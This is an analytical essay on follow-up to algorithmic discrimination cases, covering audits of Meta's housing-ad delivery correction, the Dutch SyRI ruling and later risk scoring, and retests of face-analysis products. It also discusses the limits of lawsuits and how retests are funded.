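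The first independent test of the system, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the correction on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was always above 10% without the correction, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

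The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they used the average result of the corrected adverts instead, which may make the correction look somewhat better than it is. But adverts for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women ended up with audiences of similar racial mix, which would be very unlikely if the system did nothing.

Meta had said it would also apply the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair advert on three audiences. Black users made up 60–65% of the people shown the advert without the system, and 43–44% when it carried the housing label. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, so the voluntary version did much less. The test used only one advert, but the result was the same for all three audiences.

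The correction also meant that adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost advertisers 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair advert, both groups saw it less, so equality had come partly from showing the advert to fewer people. The researchers got better results by splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which suggests that Meta could have avoided much of the lost reach and added expense.

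The researchers also found ways for Meta to meet the settlement's targets without helping many people. If the target is an equal split between men and women, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The targets also count adverts, not the people who see them. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of impressions. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could leave the biggest ones uncorrected and still meet its target for race. The researchers did not show that Meta had done this.

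The official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, was poorly placed to notice problems. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the totals it checked. Guidehouse had no disaggregated data for the reporting period, so it created artificial data to supplement its analysis, and it ran no test adverts. If Guidehouse had found that Meta missed a target, the government would have had to wait for a second failure four months later and then negotiate for at least 60 days before going to court.

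### The redesign in 2025 and 2026

Court oversight lasted until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's web page about the lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists the reviewer's reports only up to December 2024. The agreement has expired and no longer requires Meta to correct ad delivery.

Some of the targeting limits have survived. According to *Ads and Commerce*, Meta's documentation for developers, housing adverts in June 2026 still generally had a fixed age range of 18 to 65 and over and went to all genders. In September, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a Meta help page that still mentioned housing adverts. Neither page shows whether the correction to delivery is still running, but a new paired test could.

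The settlement did not cover education adverts. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, is suing Meta in Washington, D.C., for allegedly steering adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users and adverts for public universities towards white ones. Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, reports in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025) that the court refused to dismiss it in July 2025. Meta says it shows people the adverts most relevant to them. The claimants are using local discrimination and consumer protection laws, which matter more now that federal agencies give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination.

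### What followed SyRI

The Dutch judgment of February 2020 ended SyRI, but it did not stop Dutch authorities from scoring people. Soon afterwards, the employment agency and the tax service said they would critically revise their own fraud systems, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The "SyRI" welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm*. Rotterdam had given up SyRI but kept using its own welfare model until 2021. Amsterdam later built a welfare model too, then abandoned it.

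The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score until 2023 to decide which students to investigate. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and inspectors visited some of them to check their addresses. Students on vocational courses and those who lived near their parents got higher scores. In 2023 journalists reported that the students whom DUO accused of fraud were overwhelmingly from migrant families. The reporting forced DUO to stop using the score, more than three years after the SyRI judgment. The government apologised in 2024 after an outside study confirmed indirect discrimination, and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

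The government also introduced a data-sharing bill in April 2020, the month it decided not to appeal against the SyRI judgment. The bill would let four partnerships of public bodies, some with private members such as banks, combine and analyse personal data. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and the data protection authority urged the Senate to reject it. The Senate passed it in 2024, and it took effect in 2025.

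The judgment probably influenced the wording of this law. The SyRI court had objected that nobody could verify how the system selected people, and the new law forbids algorithms whose results cannot be traced and checked. But the judgment did not stop the government from combining more data. Blokker, in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, thinks later Dutch policies may be more invasive than SyRI. The comparison is loose, since three of the four partnerships deal mainly with financial or organised crime rather than benefit claimants.

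In the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, the tax authority selected parents using a risk model separate from SyRI. Blokker also treats the scandal as an application of SyRI, which is incorrect. Crediting the SyRI lawsuit with exposing the scandal therefore overstates the lawsuit's role.

### What studies of impact have found

Individual stories cannot show how often exposure works. The best-known attempt to measure its effect is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which followed up an earlier audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. That audit, Gender Shades, reported in early 2018 that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* repeated the test later that year and added Amazon and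 Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named.

"Actionable Auditing" (2019) retested the gender classification products of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the three companies named in the 2018 audit "Gender Shades". It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All three named companies had released new versions, and their overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, with the largest improvements for darker-skinned women. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4%, and Kairos's was 22.5%. These figures are now out of date, but the comparison is still one of the few that includes companies not named in the original audit.

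Raji and Buolamwini's comparison of only five companies is limited evidence that naming a company publicly makes it improve its product. They had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, the two companies that had not been named, so they could show that these companies performed worse than the others but not that they had failed to improve. The three named companies also knew which set of photographs the auditors used, and could have improved on those photographs more than on others. A better study would test every product before publication, name only some of them, and retest them all a year later. But reporters would find it hard to justify staying silent about a harmful product for the sake of the comparison.

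Birhane and colleagues' 2024 review found that only some audits led to accountability, and linked success to an audit's design, its method and the institutions around it. The Facebook case fits that finding, because the tests had the most effect once claimants and a federal department could use them. But people often design an audit with care because a lawyer or regulator is already waiting for it, so it is hard to tell whether the careful design or the lawyer or regulator made the difference.

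Research on lawsuits is thinner. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) analysed 15 civil enforcement actions in areas such as insurance, jobs and housing. Because it covers only actions that went ahead, it cannot show how often complaints lead to no action. The study of 23 Chinese investigations has a similar limit, because the researchers chose high-profile ones. Nobody has a full list of stories and lawsuits about algorithms, so any claimed success rate is a guess.

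### Criticisms of this work

Critics say that reporters and lawyers favour famous companies and sympathetic victims. The evidence partly supports them. Amazon's product was worse than those of the rivals that were named, and college adverts were challenged in court years later than housing adverts. Defenders reply that a fix can spread beyond the original case, as when Meta extended its correction to adverts for jobs and credit, but that extension had little effect in the one test of it. A better answer to the criticism would be to choose targets from registers and contracts, based on how many people each system affects.

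The Dutch experience supports a related complaint, that shutting down one system does not stop others from spreading. Ending SyRI still protected the people it would have scored, but it did not end risk scoring. Lawyers who want a wider effect need to challenge a practice that many agencies share, and reporters can ask each of those agencies what it changed after the judgment.

The Facebook case also shows that companies tend to fix the measure that critics published. In 2016 critics objected to the option to exclude racial groups, and Facebook eventually removed it. They then objected to the variables in a tool, and Facebook removed those. Both changes were real, but unequal delivery continued until the 2022 settlement required Meta to measure it. A published measure at least gives outsiders something to check, unlike a vague promise of fairness. Testers can make narrow fixes less attractive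 by keeping some test cases secret and measuring how many people benefit as well as how equal the groups are.

Judges decide only whether a system is lawful. After Ed Bridges won his case against South Wales Police in 2020, the force stopped using live facial recognition, then resumed in 2022. The force and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned tests from a national laboratory, which found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between racial groups at the settings the police used. The case had made the police find out something they should already have known, but it left people who wanted the cameras gone worse off, because the police could now defend them with evidence. Courts leave the decision about whether to use such systems at all to elected politicians, who may choose more surveillance, as the Dutch parliament did.

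A defeat in court can strengthen the system being challenged. When Eric Loomis lost in Wisconsin, COMPAS gained the qualified approval of the state's highest court, which other courts and agencies could cite. Some defeats are temporary, and both Bridges, who lost his first hearing, and Civio, which lost twice, eventually won. But a group should be more cautious about appealing a weak case than about starting one, because a higher court's ruling binds more people.

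### Who pays for follow-up

The direct costs of a retest can be small. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of adverts at $20 an advert, for a total of $1,440. ProPublica deleted its 2017 adverts as soon as Facebook approved them. Most of the expense is the time of people who can design the test and analyse the results, and grants often end before that work begins. The Digital Freedom Fund's €60,990 grant for the SyRI case, for example, supported a single lawsuit.

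A settlement can require the defendant to pay for monitoring. Facebook's 2019 settlement covered the claimants' legal work since 2016 (ACLU of Northern California, *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices*) and, by a union's account, three years of monitoring (Speed Matters, *Facebook agrees to sweeping reforms to curb discriminatory ad targeting practices*). This is better than letting the defendant choose and pay its own reviewer, because the claimants have a reason to look for failures. They may also have a reason to call the settlement a success, so academics not involved in the case should be free to run the same tests.

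Before signing an agreement with a company, lawyers should negotiate its monitoring and enforcement terms. The agreement can require the company to publish results for each group, let outsiders run test accounts or adverts, and set an automatic penalty for missing a target. It should also set out what happens when it expires. Newsrooms can schedule one retest for six months after publication and another for the month after any court supervision ends, when a company can first drop a fix without breaking an agreement.
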